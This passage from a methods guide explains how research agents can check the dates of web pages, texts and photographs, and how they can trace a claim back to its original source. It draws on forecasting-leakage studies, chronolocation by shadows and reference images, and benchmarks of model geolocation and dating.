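To measure the effect on forecasts, El Lahib and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, all with at least one page that revealed the answer. With only clean pages, its Brier score was 0.242, about the same as with no pages (0.244) and barely better than answering 50% every time (0.25). With only the pages that scored 3 or 4, its Brier score improved greatly, to 0.108. The experiment didn't test the mixture the model would have had in a real search, where those pages, about five per question, would have appeared among more than 70 clean ones.

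The AI judge is the weakest part of the audit. Two people also scored 134 of the pages, and the judge's score matched theirs for 76.1% of them, counting 0 and 1 as the same score. Most disagreements were between neighbouring scores. But the sample included at least 19 pages at each score, so it had a much higher share of pages that reveal an answer than ordinary search results do.

This matters for the question-level figures because even rare false alarms add up over 100 pages per question. If the judge wrongly gave a 4 to one page in 100, independently each time, about 63% of questions would have at least one false 4. The real rate is unknown, but it must be lower, since only 41% of the Google questions had any 4.

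The fall in the Brier score suggests that many of the flagged pages contained answers. However, the judge had the correct answers when it scored the pages, so it may also have flagged pages that only pointed toward them. The same model made the forecasts, so it could have misread a page the same way in both tasks. The judge may also have missed some leaks, because it received only selected passages of long pages. The finding that about a third of pages contained later information is probably more reliable than the question-level percentages.

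Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, had already used hand-picked examples to describe the problem. They searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and restricted the results to January to September 2024. One result was dated 14 January 2024 but highlighted the prize, which the Nobel committee didn't announce until October.

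Paleka and colleagues also point out that search engines use later information to rank old pages, a subtler problem that correct dates wouldn't solve. A search for "wuhan" restricted to the time before December 2018 prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only during the pandemic. They can't prove that later information caused this ranking, but it seems likely. An agent could therefore collect only old pages and still get a false impression of what people cared about at the time.

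### A date check in four layers

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, built an AI forecaster that checks its sources in four layers. A research agent can follow much the same procedure when it needs evidence from before a cutoff:

1. Search with the engine's date filter set to the cutoff. Murphy used Brave Search. The filter isn't reliable, but without it the agent would have to retrieve and check many more pages.
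2. Have a second language model read each result and drop any that contains information from after the cutoff, whatever date the page carries.
3. If a source keeps its history, request the version from before the cutoff, such as an old revision of a Wikipedia article or a price series that stops on that day.
4. Block pages that are likely to record the outcome, such as the prediction market page that a question came from.

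A research agent needs the fourth layer only when it must reconstruct what people knew at a given time without seeing how things turned out. The third layer has a gap because publishers sometimes revise old figures. Paleka and colleagues cite Enron, which in 2002 drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001. Many databases don't have the original numbers, so a data series that stops in 2001 may contain figures revised in 2002.

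Murphy had a different model, Grok 4.1 Fast, recheck 2,272 search results that had passed the first layer. It found later information in 341 of them (15%). The second layer had caught 320 of those, leaving 21 among the roughly 1,375 results the agent saw (1.5%). But those 21 were spread over 14 of the 76 questions on which the agent had searched the web. The second layer had also discarded 577 of the 1,931 clean results (29.9%). These figures come from using one model to assess another's decisions, and no human checked them.

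Both models made mistakes that a better prompt might prevent. The second layer dropped a page about the weather in Dijon because it mentioned June 2025, which was after the cutoff, although the page only described typical June weather. Grok flagged a page about the conflict in Ethiopia because the title of a link on it contained a date three days after the cutoff, although the main text had no information from after the cutoff. The prompt should instruct the model to distinguish events that have happened from planned events and general descriptions, and the main text from the links around it.

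Murphy's system discards suspect pages, which makes sense for a forecaster with plenty of other pages to read. A research agent may need that particular page, in which case it should look for an archived copy from before the cutoff. Paleka and colleagues note that discarding a page can also make a forecaster look better than it is, because an earlier version may have contained evidence that pointed to the wrong answer.

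### What a false date does to an agent's choice of sources

A false date can also affect which sources an agent reads. In some search systems, a language model reorders the results by relevance before anyone opens them. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether publication dates alone change that order.

They had seven language models rank 100 passages for each of 129 queries from two standard test collections. They then put an invented publication date at the start of every passage. The last-ranked passage got 1 January 2025, and each other passage got a date one year earlier than the passage ranked just below it, so the top passage's date was in 1926. The models then ranked the passages again.

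The average date of the top ten passages shifted 0.8 to 4.8 years later, depending on the model and the collection. One passage moved 95 places in the ranking. Sorting purely by date would have made the top ten 90 years newer, so date was far from the main influence on the ranking.

Fang and colleagues also had four open models choose the more relevant of two passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. The researchers then added a 1980 date to the chosen passage and a 2025 date to the other, and asked again. Qwen2.5-72B switched to the passage dated 2025 in 8.9% of pairs on average, and LLaMA3-8B in 25.2%.

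These numbers probably overstate the effect of the dates. In the ranking test, the top ten passages started with the oldest dates, so any reshuffling, even a random one, would have made the top ten newer. Fang and colleagues report no comparison in which the models ranked the passages a second time without dates, or in which the preferred passage got the newer date, so some of the changes may be ordinary instability. The models are also from 2024 or earlier, and within each family the larger one was generally less affected, so current models may do better.

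One easy precaution is to hide the dates while a model ranks passages for relevance and check them afterwards. That wouldn't work in the Eastmere case, because the user asked about a particular day and a page's relevance depends partly on its date. The agent has to check the date before it ranks the page.

### Dating a text from its language

Some texts, such as a scanned leaflet or a passage copied without its source, have no usable date. An agent can still work out the earliest possible date for such a text from the events it mentions and from words or meanings that came into use at a known time.

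The Oxford English Dictionary gives the year of the first known use of each sense of a word. *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (Fittschen, Li et al., 2025) uses these years to build a test for language models. According to the dictionary, people have called a phone line "dead" since 1882 and a place where police keep towed cars a "pound" since 1970. People may have used a word for some time before it appeared in print, so an agent dating a text should allow a margin before the dictionary's year.

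New spellings can also help date a text. A German text with *dass* in place of *daß* was probably written after the spelling reform of 1996, unless the writer was Swiss. But a later editor may have modernised the spelling, in which case it dates the edition, not the original text.

Old-fashioned words can only make a period more or less likely; they don't set a latest possible date, because anyone can go on using them. Fittschen and colleagues trained small language models on texts from five separate periods between 1750 and 1940, and tested them on a sentence in which "cholera" is a disease of pigs. The model for 1750–1820 ranked the word about 12th among its predictions, while the model for 1910–1940 ranked it outside the top 100. That fits the history of the word, which came to mean one particular human disease. But the model for 1820–1850 also ranked it outside the top 100, although the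 dictionary first records this sense in 1837.

Style is also evidence of a text's date, though it is harder to pinpoint. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares two explanations of why blood flows. An 1888 medical textbook has "the real cause" where a modern language model wrote "the primary driver". All of these words existed in 1888, but the phrase "primary driver" was rare before 1960.

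Underwood and colleagues trained a smaller model to date short passages so that they could measure how well language models imitate prose from 1831 to 1930. They drew 66,000 passages from 4,325 texts, with 2,000 passages for each decade from the 1700s to the 2020s. They kept each author's work in either the training set or the test set, so that the model couldn't score well by recognising an author. The model gives each passage a probability for each of 36 ten-year periods. Its average error on unseen passages from 1831 to 1930 was 16.7 years, using a measure that accounts for the whole spread of probabilities.

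They compare the model's date for each passage with its dates for genuine passages of similar length from within ten years of the supposed date. If the model dates a passage to 1907 that is supposedly from 1880, that means little until one knows how it dates genuine passages from 1880. An agent could make the same comparison and treat a passage as suspect if the model dates it later than nearly all the genuine ones.

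An agent can combine evidence from style and vocabulary. Suppose it finds a scan of an undated leaflet about parking in Eastmere. The leaflet mentions the police car pound, and a web archive captured the scan in 2011. A date predictor gives the leaflet a probability of 0.4 for the 1960s, 0.4 for the 1970s and 0.2 for the 1980s. The word "pound" makes the 1960s very unlikely. If the agent drops that decade, the probability rises to 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67, for the 1970s and to about 0.33 for the 1980s. The firm limits remain roughly 1970, from the word "pound", and 2011, from the archive capture.

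This method is far too coarse for most web pages, since it can't distinguish a page written in 2023 from one written in 2026. Writers and language models can also imitate an older style, so a text in convincing 1880s prose may be recent. When Underwood and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to write as if in a given year, the predictor dated its answers only 4.0 years too late on average.

### Recalling a date and inferring one

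A language model can also date a text by remembering the work. Fittschen and colleagues needed publication dates for a large collection of old books, so they tested three models on 1,054 works whose dates they had established by hand. GPT-4o came within one year of the correct date for 82% of them, GPT-4 for 74% and Llama 3.3 for 63%. The prompt contained only the title and the author's name, so the test measured recall rather than inference from the text.

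When GPT-4o was wrong, it was usually off by more than ten years. Allowing an error of ten years raised its score only from 82% to 84%, while GPT-4's rose from 74% to 89%. The comparison probably favours GPT-4o a little, because Fittschen and colleagues searched library records and trade journals for better dates for the works GPT-4o had missed, and then accepted either the old date or the new one.

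An agent can usually check a recalled date in a library catalogue, but that is the date of the work, and the page may reproduce a later edition. The model has nothing to recall for an unknown person's letter or a page from last month, so its score on catalogued books doesn't show how well it would date such a letter or page.

A test of whether a model can infer a text's date must hide the title and author and use texts that the model hasn't memorised. Underwood and colleagues checked for memorisation by removing unusual names from passages in 16 little-known books and asking four models to fill them in. The models got none right in 240 attempts. An agent can do a rougher check by asking the model to identify the work before asking for its date. If the model names a work, the agent should look it up. If the model can't name one, the agent should record which words and references the estimate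 depends on, so that others can check them.

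## Dating photographs and videos from what they show

An agent can use what a photograph shows to estimate when it was taken, even without a caption, metadata or an older copy. Shop signs, buildings and street banners change over time, so the agent can compare them with those in dated photographs of the same place. Shadows also help, because their length and direction depend on the day and the hour. Open-source investigators call this chronolocation, and on a busy street it can narrow the date of a picture to a few weeks.

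If Ruth Hale had deleted her post of the Eastmere flood and no archive had saved the *Courier*'s page, the agent would have only the photograph. To date it, the agent would need a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) and a way to find dated pictures of the same High Street.

### Fixing the place first

Investigators normally start with geolocation, which means working out where the camera stood. They compare landmarks, road layouts and landforms in the picture with satellite maps until they can give coordinates, according to *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026), by fact-checkers at the Chinese news outlet The Paper (澎湃新闻). They need the location first because they search for reference images by place and because the sun's height depends on latitude. A wrong location can also lead to a wrong date. CJR's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* reports that chatbots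 tested on news photographs often got the date wrong when they got the location wrong.

An investigator who knows when a video was filmed can use the sun to help find where. GIJN, a network of investigative journalism organisations, republished a tutorial by Youri van der Weide of the investigative group Bellingcat about a video from an Instagram story. The video was timestamped 4:31 p.m. on 22 November 2020 and showed a low sun over the sea, to the right of the person filming. Van der Weide guessed that the city was Lisbon, where the sun was in the southwest at that hour. The camera must have faced south, so the sea was to the south and the avenue in the video ran from east to west. That ruled out the south bank of the Tagus and the shore northeast of the city. Van der Weide then searched the coast to the west and found the avenue in the town of Oeiras within ten minutes.

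An investigator who has used a shadow and the time to find the place can't then use the same shadow to confirm the time. A shadow gives only two measurements, its length and direction, and those aren't enough to work out the latitude, day and hour together.

### Narrowing the range with reference images

Once the place is known, the investigator lists everything in the frame that changes over time. Bellingcat's guide *Chronolocation* suggests details such as building fronts, construction sites, shop signs, leaves, bus stops, graffiti, banners and advertisements. The investigator then looks for dated images of the same spot and uses any differences to narrow the range of possible dates. Google Street View is a good source because it keeps images from earlier years. Other mapping services, satellite images and visitors' videos can fill its gaps. All of these are scarcer for quiet places, so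 the method would probably work less well in Eastmere than in a capital city.

Sometimes a couple of details are enough to find a probable date. One picture in the guide shows the area outside Citi Field, a baseball stadium in New York, with the year 2017 on the lamp-post banners. A wooden frame in the picture has the name of the charity Habitat for Humanity and the slogan "Home is the Key". Habitat's website dates the launch of that campaign to 3 April 2017, the day of the New York Mets' first game of the season. Bellingcat treats 3 April as the probable date and suggests asking the charity to confirm it, which seems wise because the frame may have stood there longer than a day.

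Reference images need dates too, and as with the copies of the flood photograph, an upload date shows only that an image existed by then. It is therefore a poor guide to the earliest date an undated picture could have been taken. Suppose the undated picture shows a shop's new sign, and someone uploaded a photograph of the old one on 14 June. That person may have taken the photograph in April, and the shop may have changed the sign in May, so the undated picture could be from before 14 June.

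This weakness affects a case in the guide. A Facebook account in the name of Ruslan Boshirov posted a photograph of Prague's Old Town Square on 11 October 2014. Boshirov was the cover name of a man accused of poisoning the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal, so the date of a visit to Prague mattered. A gallery in the background has three artists' names on its front. Photographs uploaded on 4 and 14 June 2014 show only two names, and one uploaded on 17 June shows all three. Bellingcat concluded that the post shows the square as it looked between mid-June and 11 October. The October limit is firm, but the June limit assumes that people uploaded their pictures of the two names soon after taking them.

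### A street in Istanbul

The guide's longest example is a photograph of İstiklal Avenue, a busy street in Istanbul. It shows a mural on the scaffolding of a construction site, several shops, and a lamp-post banner with the dates "28 eylül" and "12 kas…" (28 September and 12 November) but no year.

A Street View image from October 2015 showed the same mural, and one from 2018 showed that the mural and the scaffolding were gone. The artist's signature led to an Instagram account, where a post from 8 October 2015 showed the artist painting the mural. A press release showed that the cultural centre behind the scaffolding had reopened in September 2017.

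The banner's dates could therefore belong to 2015, 2016 or, if the scaffolding had stayed up after the reopening, 2017. The Street View image from October 2015 has no such banners, which makes 2015 unlikely. Street View had nothing from 2016, so Bellingcat looked for videos. A walking tour uploaded to YouTube on 6 November 2016 showed banners on the same stretch of street, but the uploader could have filmed it earlier. Facebook live streams were better evidence because they carry the time of the broadcast. Streams from late October and early November 2016 showed yellow and navy banners like those in the photograph.

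More live streams, photographs and news reports showed that the banners changed colour several times during the festival they advertised. This let Bellingcat narrow the range to between 18 October and 10 November 2016.

| Clue | Which end it moved | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Street View image from 2018 without the mural | Latest, to 2018 | Nobody put the same mural back later |
| Instagram post of the artist at work | Earliest, to 8 October 2015 | The artist posted it on the day, not weeks afterwards |
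| Reopening of the cultural centre | Latest, to September 2017 | The scaffolding came down by then |
| No banners in October 2015 | Earliest, to autumn 2016 | Any festival banners that year would have been up when Street View's camera passed |
| Turkish flags on the lamp posts in a live stream | Earliest, to 23 September 2016 | The festival banners were not up yet anywhere on that stretch |
| Bronze and navy banners at the festival's opening | Earliest, to 28 September 2016 | The yellow and navy ones had not hung before the opening |
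| Light blue and navy banners in a report on a bomb scare | Earliest, to 14 October 2016 | The yellow and navy ones had not hung earlier in the festival |
| First known images of yellow and navy banners | Earliest, to 18 October 2016 | No older image of them exists |
| White and yellow banners in their place | Latest, to 10 November 2016 | The yellow and navy ones did not return |

The image that sets the limit of 18 October proves that the yellow and navy banners were up by then, but they may have gone up a day or two before. The guide's last firm evidence of a different colour is from 14 October. A cautious agent would therefore report 14 October to 10 November, or give Bellingcat's range and explain that it depends on how complete the set of reference images is. The error is unlikely to be more than a few days, because the guide has many reference images and an event calendar in the local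 media largely matched the changes of colour.

A much wider date range is often enough, as in Eastmere. The 2018 Street View image would by itself refute a caption that dated the photograph to 2019.

### What the length of a shadow gives

In daylight, a shadow can help date a picture without any reference images. The sun's height in the sky follows from the formula

sin *h* = sin *φ* sin *δ* + cos *φ* cos *δ* cos *H*.

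Here *h* is the angle between the sun and the horizon, and *φ* is the latitude of the place, positive in the northern hemisphere. The declination *δ* is the latitude at which the sun passes directly overhead on that day. It moves from −23.4° in December to +23.4° in June and back. The hour angle *H* is zero at solar noon, when the sun is highest, and increases by 15° every hour, so it is negative before noon.

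On level ground, the length of an upright object's shadow equals the object's height divided by tan *h*, where *h* is the sun's angle above the horizon. An investigator who can measure the height and the shadow can therefore calculate *h*.

Istanbul lies at 41° N. Suppose a lamp post on İstiklal Avenue cast a shadow 1.23 times its own height at solar noon.

1. The tangent of *h* is 1 / 1.23, or about 0.813, so the sun was 39° above the horizon.
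2. At solar noon *H* is zero, and for any place north of the tropics the formula reduces to *h* = 90° − *φ* + *δ*.
3. The declination was therefore 39° − 90° + 41° = −10°.
4. The sun has that declination on about 20 October, on its way south, and again on about 21 February, on its way back.

The shadow fits both October and February, so the investigator needs a second clue to determine the season. The festival banner would be enough on İstiklal Avenue, and the leaves on the trees might be enough elsewhere. The sun also follows almost the same path every year, so the investigator has to get the year from something else, such as the mural.

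In October and February the declination changes by a little over a third of a degree per day, so an error of 2° in the sun's height shifts the date by five or six days. The method is much less precise around midwinter and midsummer. The noon sun stays within roughly 2° of its lowest height for about three weeks on either side of 21 December, so a measurement with that error could fit any day in a six-week period.

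### What the direction of a shadow gives

A shadow points directly away from the sun. North of the tropics it points west of north shortly before solar noon, due north at solar noon and east of north shortly afterwards. Investigators draw the shadow's line on a satellite map, read off its compass bearing, and take the opposite bearing as the sun's. If they know the date, this gives the time of day. If they don't, they can combine the sun's bearing *A*, measured clockwise from north, with its height:

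sin *δ* = sin *φ* sin *h* + cos *φ* cos *h* cos *A*.

This gives the declination, and the first formula then gives the size of the hour angle. The bearing shows whether the picture was taken before or after noon.

Cylab's *Shadow analysis #1* (2025), a tutorial from a research lab in Brussels, dates a photograph of a rubbish bin from the bin's shadow. The bin was 107 cm high and its shadow 140 cm long, so the sun was 37.4° above the horizon. The sun's bearing was 187.19°, just past due south. At Brussels' latitude of 50.84°, the formulas give a declination of about −1.5° and a time about 23 minutes after solar noon. The tutorial instead uses SunCalc, a website that displays the sun's position for any place, date and time, and arrives at 13:13 on 18 March 2025, the correct day. Solar noon in Brussels was about 12:51 by the clock, so the formulas and the website agree on the time to within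 a minute or so.

They agree less well on the date, because the sun has a declination of −1.5° on about 16 March and again on about 26 September. The two-day difference in March is an ordinary measurement error. The September date is a bigger problem, and the tutorial doesn't mention it, perhaps because its author had taken the photograph and knew the date. An agent that didn't know would have to report both dates.

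Investigators usually can't measure the object and its shadow directly, so some measure them in pixels. Cylab's *Shadow analysis #2* (2025) tries this on the same bin, from a position where the shadow runs partly towards or away from the camera. Perspective shortens the shadow in the image, which raises the calculated height of the sun from 37.4° to 44.6°. The tutorial concludes that the sun is in that position only in July and August. By the formula, though, it is there in early April and early September, so the error in March is about two and a half weeks rather than four months. A second photograph, taken with the camera facing at right angles to the shadow, gave 35.2°, about 2° off. An agent that measures in pixels should check which way the shadow runs before relying on the result.

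Near midday, a shadow's direction indicates the time more precisely than its length does. According to Cylab, on the day of the bin photograph the sun's height changed by 1° between 12:30 and 13:30, compared with 10° between 8:30 and 9:30. But the sun's bearing changed by 7° in the first 23 minutes after solar noon.

An agent can also use shadows to test a claimed date. *Validating the Contextual Information of Outdoor Images for Photo Misuse Detection* (2018) describes a method that calculates the sun's height and bearing from shadows to check the time and place attached to a photograph. If Hale's photograph had shown a clear shadow at noon, the agent could have tested the date of 14 October this way. Anywhere north of the tropics, the noon sun is about 6.5° higher on that day than on 9 February, so a measurement with an error of 2° would show the difference.

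### Weather, satellite images and metadata

Weather records are useful mainly for ruling dates out. If a picture shows a dry street in sunshine and the nearest weather station recorded rain all day, the claimed date is probably wrong. Even then, the mismatch isn't conclusive, because it can rain at the station and not on the street. A match proves little, because many days have the same weather.

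Satellite images can show when a building went up or when a field was under water. But a satellite may pass only every few days, and clouds may hide the ground when it does. The images on map websites can also be older than they seem. Van der Weide warns that the default satellite view of Oeiras might not show the roundabout in the Instagram video, because the roundabout was new. An agent that compared the video with the satellite image without checking the image's date could have rejected the right street.

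File metadata can give the exact second someone took a picture, if the camera's clock was right and nobody has edited the file. Comparing the metadata with the scene can reveal large errors. Willison (2025), a programmer, describes a model noticing that a scene looked like coffee country in the Andes, although the image's metadata gave coordinates in suburban Bangkok. A false date is harder to catch this way, particularly if it is in the right season.

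An indoor video may have no shadow to measure, but some lamps flicker in time with the mains electricity, whose frequency constantly varies slightly. Studies cited in the 2018 paper on photo misuse found that the pattern of these variations can serve as a timestamp. Dating a video this way requires a recording of the grid's frequency from the same period and enough detail in the video to detect the flicker.

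### How well chatbots find the place

Bellingcat has tested chatbots on geolocation several times. In June 2025 it gave 25 of its staff's travel photographs to 20 models and used Google Lens, a reverse image search tool, for comparison. A few ChatGPT models did slightly better than Google Lens and the rest did worse, according to The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025). The best was OpenAI's o4-mini-high.

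GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports a second trial two months later, with more models and without five photographs that Bellingcat had since published. Bellingcat scored each answer from 0, for no attempt, to 10, for a correct and specific answer such as the right neighbourhood or trail. Google's AI Mode, a search tool based on Gemini, came first. OpenAI's GPT-5 did considerably worse than the older o4-mini-high, which OpenAI had by then withdrawn. Upgrading an agent's model may therefore not make it better at geolocation.

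One photograph showed a hotel on the beach at Noordwijk in the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. Many older models identified the country correctly but placed the hotel in Scheveningen, another seaside town with a Ferris wheel. GPT-5's Thinking and Pro versions placed it on a beach in France. Only AI Mode identified Noordwijk. The Scheveningen wheel stands on a pier, so comparing the two places would have revealed the mistake. An agent that skipped this comparison would then date the photograph using reference images of the wrong town.

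The scoring isn't ideal for investigators. Giving no answer scores zero, which may favour models that guess over models that decline to answer when uncertain. An answer can also get full marks for naming a neighbourhood, while the Istanbul example required the exact stretch of street.

These models are now old. In September 2026 Anthropic claimed that its models were approaching "superhuman capabilities for geolocating outdoor photos", and Bellingcat ran new tests in response. Postma and Ramalho (2026), in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, found big improvements but concluded that humans remain key. The 2025 rankings therefore do not show which model an agent should use today. The agent should still check any place a model suggests against maps and street-level images.

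### How well models date a picture

Tests of image dating measure quite different things, so a good score on one may mean little for dating a news photograph. In *A Matter of Time*, Tekaya, Waldner and Zeppelzauer (2025) tested 37 models on TIME10k, a collection of 10,091 images of objects such as cars, phones and ships. The correct answer was the year the object first appeared, not the year the photograph was taken. Knowing that year helps set the earliest possible date for a photograph, as the bakery sign did in Eastmere.

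Most of these models score how well an image matches a piece of text instead of writing answers, so Tekaya and colleagues compared each image with a sentence such as "Was built in the year 1994" for every year from 1700 to 2024 and took the best match. The best model's average error was 6.2 years overall, about 2.6 years for cars and phones, and 33 years for musical instruments. When they used the bare year instead of the full sentence, the average error of EVA-CLIP, one of the stronger models, rose from 7 years to 48.

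Even an error of 2.6 years is too large for setting a firm limit on a date. If a model dated a 2016 car to 2019, an agent would wrongly rule out three years. The agent should use the model to identify the car and then look up when it went on sale. The model could also give a range. *Uncertainty-Aware Art-Historical Dating with Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this for works of art, with intervals calibrated to contain the true date at about the stated rate. It also cites earlier work in which OpenCLIP, a model of the same general type as those in TIME10k, dated historical press photographs poorly and with a bias towards certain periods.

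In *Seeing Time*, Zhou, Qing and colleagues (2026) test a task closer to dating a news photograph. They showed ten models 1,028 photographs from 1952 to 2025, of subjects such as sports events, summits and disasters, and asked for the year. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the exact year for 55.6% of them, with an average error of 1.9 years. GPT-5.2 was exactly right for 41.0%, with an average error of 3.6 years. InternVL3.5-8B did worst, at 13.4% and 12.4 years.

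The choice of photographs makes the test harder than real work in some ways and easier in others. Zhou and colleagues removed pictures with a visible year, like the banners at Citi Field, which would help an investigator. They also removed street scenes without clear clues to their date, which are some of the hardest cases. Many of the remaining photographs come from famous events. A model that recognises a World Cup final can recall its year without inferring anything from clothes or cars, but that won't help it date a flood in a small town.

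The same paper tests for a visual shortcut. A model sees two colour photographs of the same kind of subject and has to choose the older one. The researchers then repeat the question with only the older photograph in grey, and again with only the newer one in grey. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Model | Both in colour | Older one in grey | Newer one in grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.3% | 88.2% | 78.8% |
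| GPT-5.2 | 77.0% | 86.3% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.8% | 87.5% | 55.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 64.9% | 90.6% | 24.9% |
| Average of all ten models | 70.9% | 84.5% | 47.3% |

The models associate grey with age. InternVL3.5-8B was wrong about three quarters of the time when the newer picture was grey. The effect was smaller for electronics, where designs change visibly from year to year, than for politics and sport. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 7.5 points, and newer models may lose less. Still, an agent comparing two pictures could turn both grey first, which would remove the misleading difference but also any real information in the colours.

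*Chronological Blindness* (Goswami and Deep, 2026) reports a much larger gap between models and people, but on a task that has little to do with photographs. Its test, ChronoSight, has 1,000 questions about simple computer-drawn images, such as a green stem that gets taller or a rectangle that turns from silver to rust. Models have to put four images in order, judge how far along a process is, estimate the time between two images, tell whether a sequence runs backwards, or find the image that doesn't belong. People averaged 0.89, and the best of eight small open models averaged 0.40.

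Part of that gap arises because a model scored zero if it didn't reply in the required format. Several models also have identical scores on some tasks, which could mean that they gave the same answer every time. The paper also reports one model's accuracy on the same time-gap questions as 0.189 in a table and zero in the text. Goswami and Deep acknowledge that a model could do well on drawings and badly on photographs, or the reverse. ChronoSight therefore gives almost no indication of how well an agent would date a news photograph.

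Other researchers have trained models to estimate the season and the hour, which the sun method calculates by geometry. Shatwell, Dave and colleagues (2025), in *GT-Loc*, tested their model on images from outdoor webcams that it had not seen in training. Its average error was 1.4 months and 2.7 hours. The month estimates are a real improvement on chance, which would give an average error of three months. The hour estimates are less impressive, because if the pictures were spread evenly between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m., always answering 12:30 would do about as well. The model doesn't estimate the year, so for a question like the one about Eastmere it could at most help to separate February from October.

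Bellingcat's method depends on knowing the location, but in one test location hardly helped models date photographs. Li, Chen and Wang (2026), in *GTPred*, gave 15 models 370 photographs spanning more than 120 years and asked for both the year and the location. Gemini 3 Pro was best at both, scoring 0.88 out of 1 for the year and 0.85 for the location. When the researchers removed location from the task for six of the models, four scored higher on the year.

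This doesn't contradict the investigators, because Li and colleagues ran all the models without internet access. A place name helps with chronolocation mainly by leading to dated pictures of the same spot, which these models couldn't look up. A research agent can look them up if its developers give it the tools. *TIGeR* (Shatwell, Swetha and Shah, 2026) presents a system for part of this problem. The system takes a picture and a target time and searches for an image of the same place at that time, but its published dating results concern the time of year and the time of day. To narrow down a date as Bellingcat did in Istanbul, an agent also needs reference images from known years.

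## Tracing a claim to its original author

The user in the Eastmere case asked how high the water rose, which a photograph can show only roughly. Suppose the agent turns to written reports and finds a news portal page that puts the height at two metres. Before citing the page, the agent should find out who first gave that figure, because the portal's staff almost certainly didn't measure the river.

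### Who made the page and who made the claim

An item's author wrote the text or took the picture. The publisher first released it, the uploader put a particular copy online, and a republisher released it again, with or without permission. Ruth Hale was both the author and the uploader of the flood photograph, and the *Courier* republished it. To trace a claim, the agent also needs to know who first stated it, and that person may not have written any of the pages where it appears. If a reporter quotes the mayor on the height of the water, the mayor is the source of the figure even though the reporter wrote the article.

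Most pages display only one or two of these names.

| What the agent finds | Name on the page | Who supplied the claim | Clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency copy | The newspaper that ran it | A news agency's reporter, or someone the reporter quoted | The agency's name or initials at the start or end |
| Press release run as news | A staff writer, or nobody | The organisation's press office | The same quotations on the organisation's own website |
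| Aggregator page | The portal | The newspaper that supplied the article | A credit line, or a link in the page's code to the main version |
| Machine summary | The search engine or website | The pages that the model read, if it read any | Links beside the summary |

Claims in machine summaries are the hardest to trace, because a model can combine statements from several pages into a sentence that appears on none of them. The agent can use a summary's links to find sources, but it shouldn't cite the summary as evidence for the claim.

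### Following "according to"

To trace a claim, an agent can work backwards from the page it found:

1. Find the words that pass the claim on, such as "according to" or "a report found", and note the person or document they name.
2. Find that document and open it. If it also credits someone else, repeat the step.
3. Compare the wording, numbers and units of each version with the one before. A version with a fuller quotation or a more exact figure is often closer to the origin, although a later writer may have added details.
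4. Stop at the version the others depend on, ideally one by someone who measured, saw or decided the thing in question.
5. Cite that version. If the agent can't open it, it should cite the page it did read and name the original in the sentence.

In Eastmere, the portal credits a news agency, the agency's report credits the mayor, and the mayor's statement on the town's website gives two metres with no method of measurement. The agent then looks up the river authority's record, which shows a peak of 1.4 metres at the gauge. Both figures could be right if the mayor meant the depth of water in the lowest street and the gauge measures the river at the bridge. The agent should report both and explain what each one measures, if it can find out. If it had stopped at the portal, it would have given the user only the two-metre figure.

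Researchers who study citations make this kind of mistake too. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) write that "commercially deployed models" hallucinate 11% to 57% of citations, and they credit the range to *CiteAudit* (Yuan, Shi and colleagues, 2026). But the current version of *CiteAudit* doesn't include that range. It tests how well tools detect faulty references, not how often models invent them.

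The range almost certainly comes from Naser (2026). *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* reports rates of 11.4% to 56.8% for ten "commercially deployed" models, which matches both the numbers and the phrase. Naser asked the models for references without giving them a search tool, a condition that was omitted when the range was repeated. The range is therefore weak evidence about research agents, which find their sources by searching.

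### Twelve pages and one witness

Suppose the agent finds twelve pages that all say the water reached two metres. One is the news agency's report and the other eleven are copies of it. The agent has only one independent source for the figure, because if the agency got it wrong, all twelve pages are wrong.

The difference is easy to calculate. Let *L* be how many times likelier a source is to give the figure if it is true than if it is false. For independent sources,

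odds after reading = odds before reading × *L*₁ × *L*₂ × … × *L*ₙ.

Suppose the agent starts with even odds and each independent report has an *L* of 3. One raises the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%, and twelve would raise them to 3¹², or about 531,000 to 1. But a site that automatically republishes the agency's report would print "two metres" whether or not the figure was right, so its *L* is 1, and eleven such copies leave the probability at 75%.

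Copies can fall between these extremes. If an editor at one of the papers phoned the river authority before running the report, that paper's version is a partial check. Two sources can also be dependent when neither copied the other. If the *Courier* and the agency both took the figure from the mayor's statement, the mayor is its only source.

An agent can find out which pages depend on each other by looking for shared wording, quotations and credits. Shared mistakes, such as the same misspelt street name, are particularly good evidence. The agent should check independence for each claim rather than each page, because a *Courier* article may have original interviews with residents and still take the height of the water from the agency.

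### When sources cite each other

Sometimes the source cited for a claim took it from the page that cites it. In February 2009, shortly before Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg became Germany's economics minister, someone added "Wilhelm" to his long list of first names on German Wikipedia. Several news outlets, including Spiegel Online, copied the invented name. When Wikipedia's editors asked for evidence, someone cited Spiegel Online's article. The person who made the edit then explained it on BILDblog, a German media blog.

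An agent that compared Wikipedia with Spiegel Online at that point would have found a reference work and a major news outlet in agreement, with a citation connecting them. Checking the dates would have exposed the error. The agent could have used Wikipedia's page history to find the edit that added the name, then searched for an earlier source and found none.

Something similar now happens with scientific references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a growing number of works that have a Google Scholar entry only because papers cite them, and that the researchers could not link to any real publication. A researcher or agent who looks up such a title may take the entry as proof that the work exists. In a survey of 94 researchers reported in *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), 41.5% of authors admitted to pasting ready-made reference entries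 without checking them, which would help an invented reference spread.

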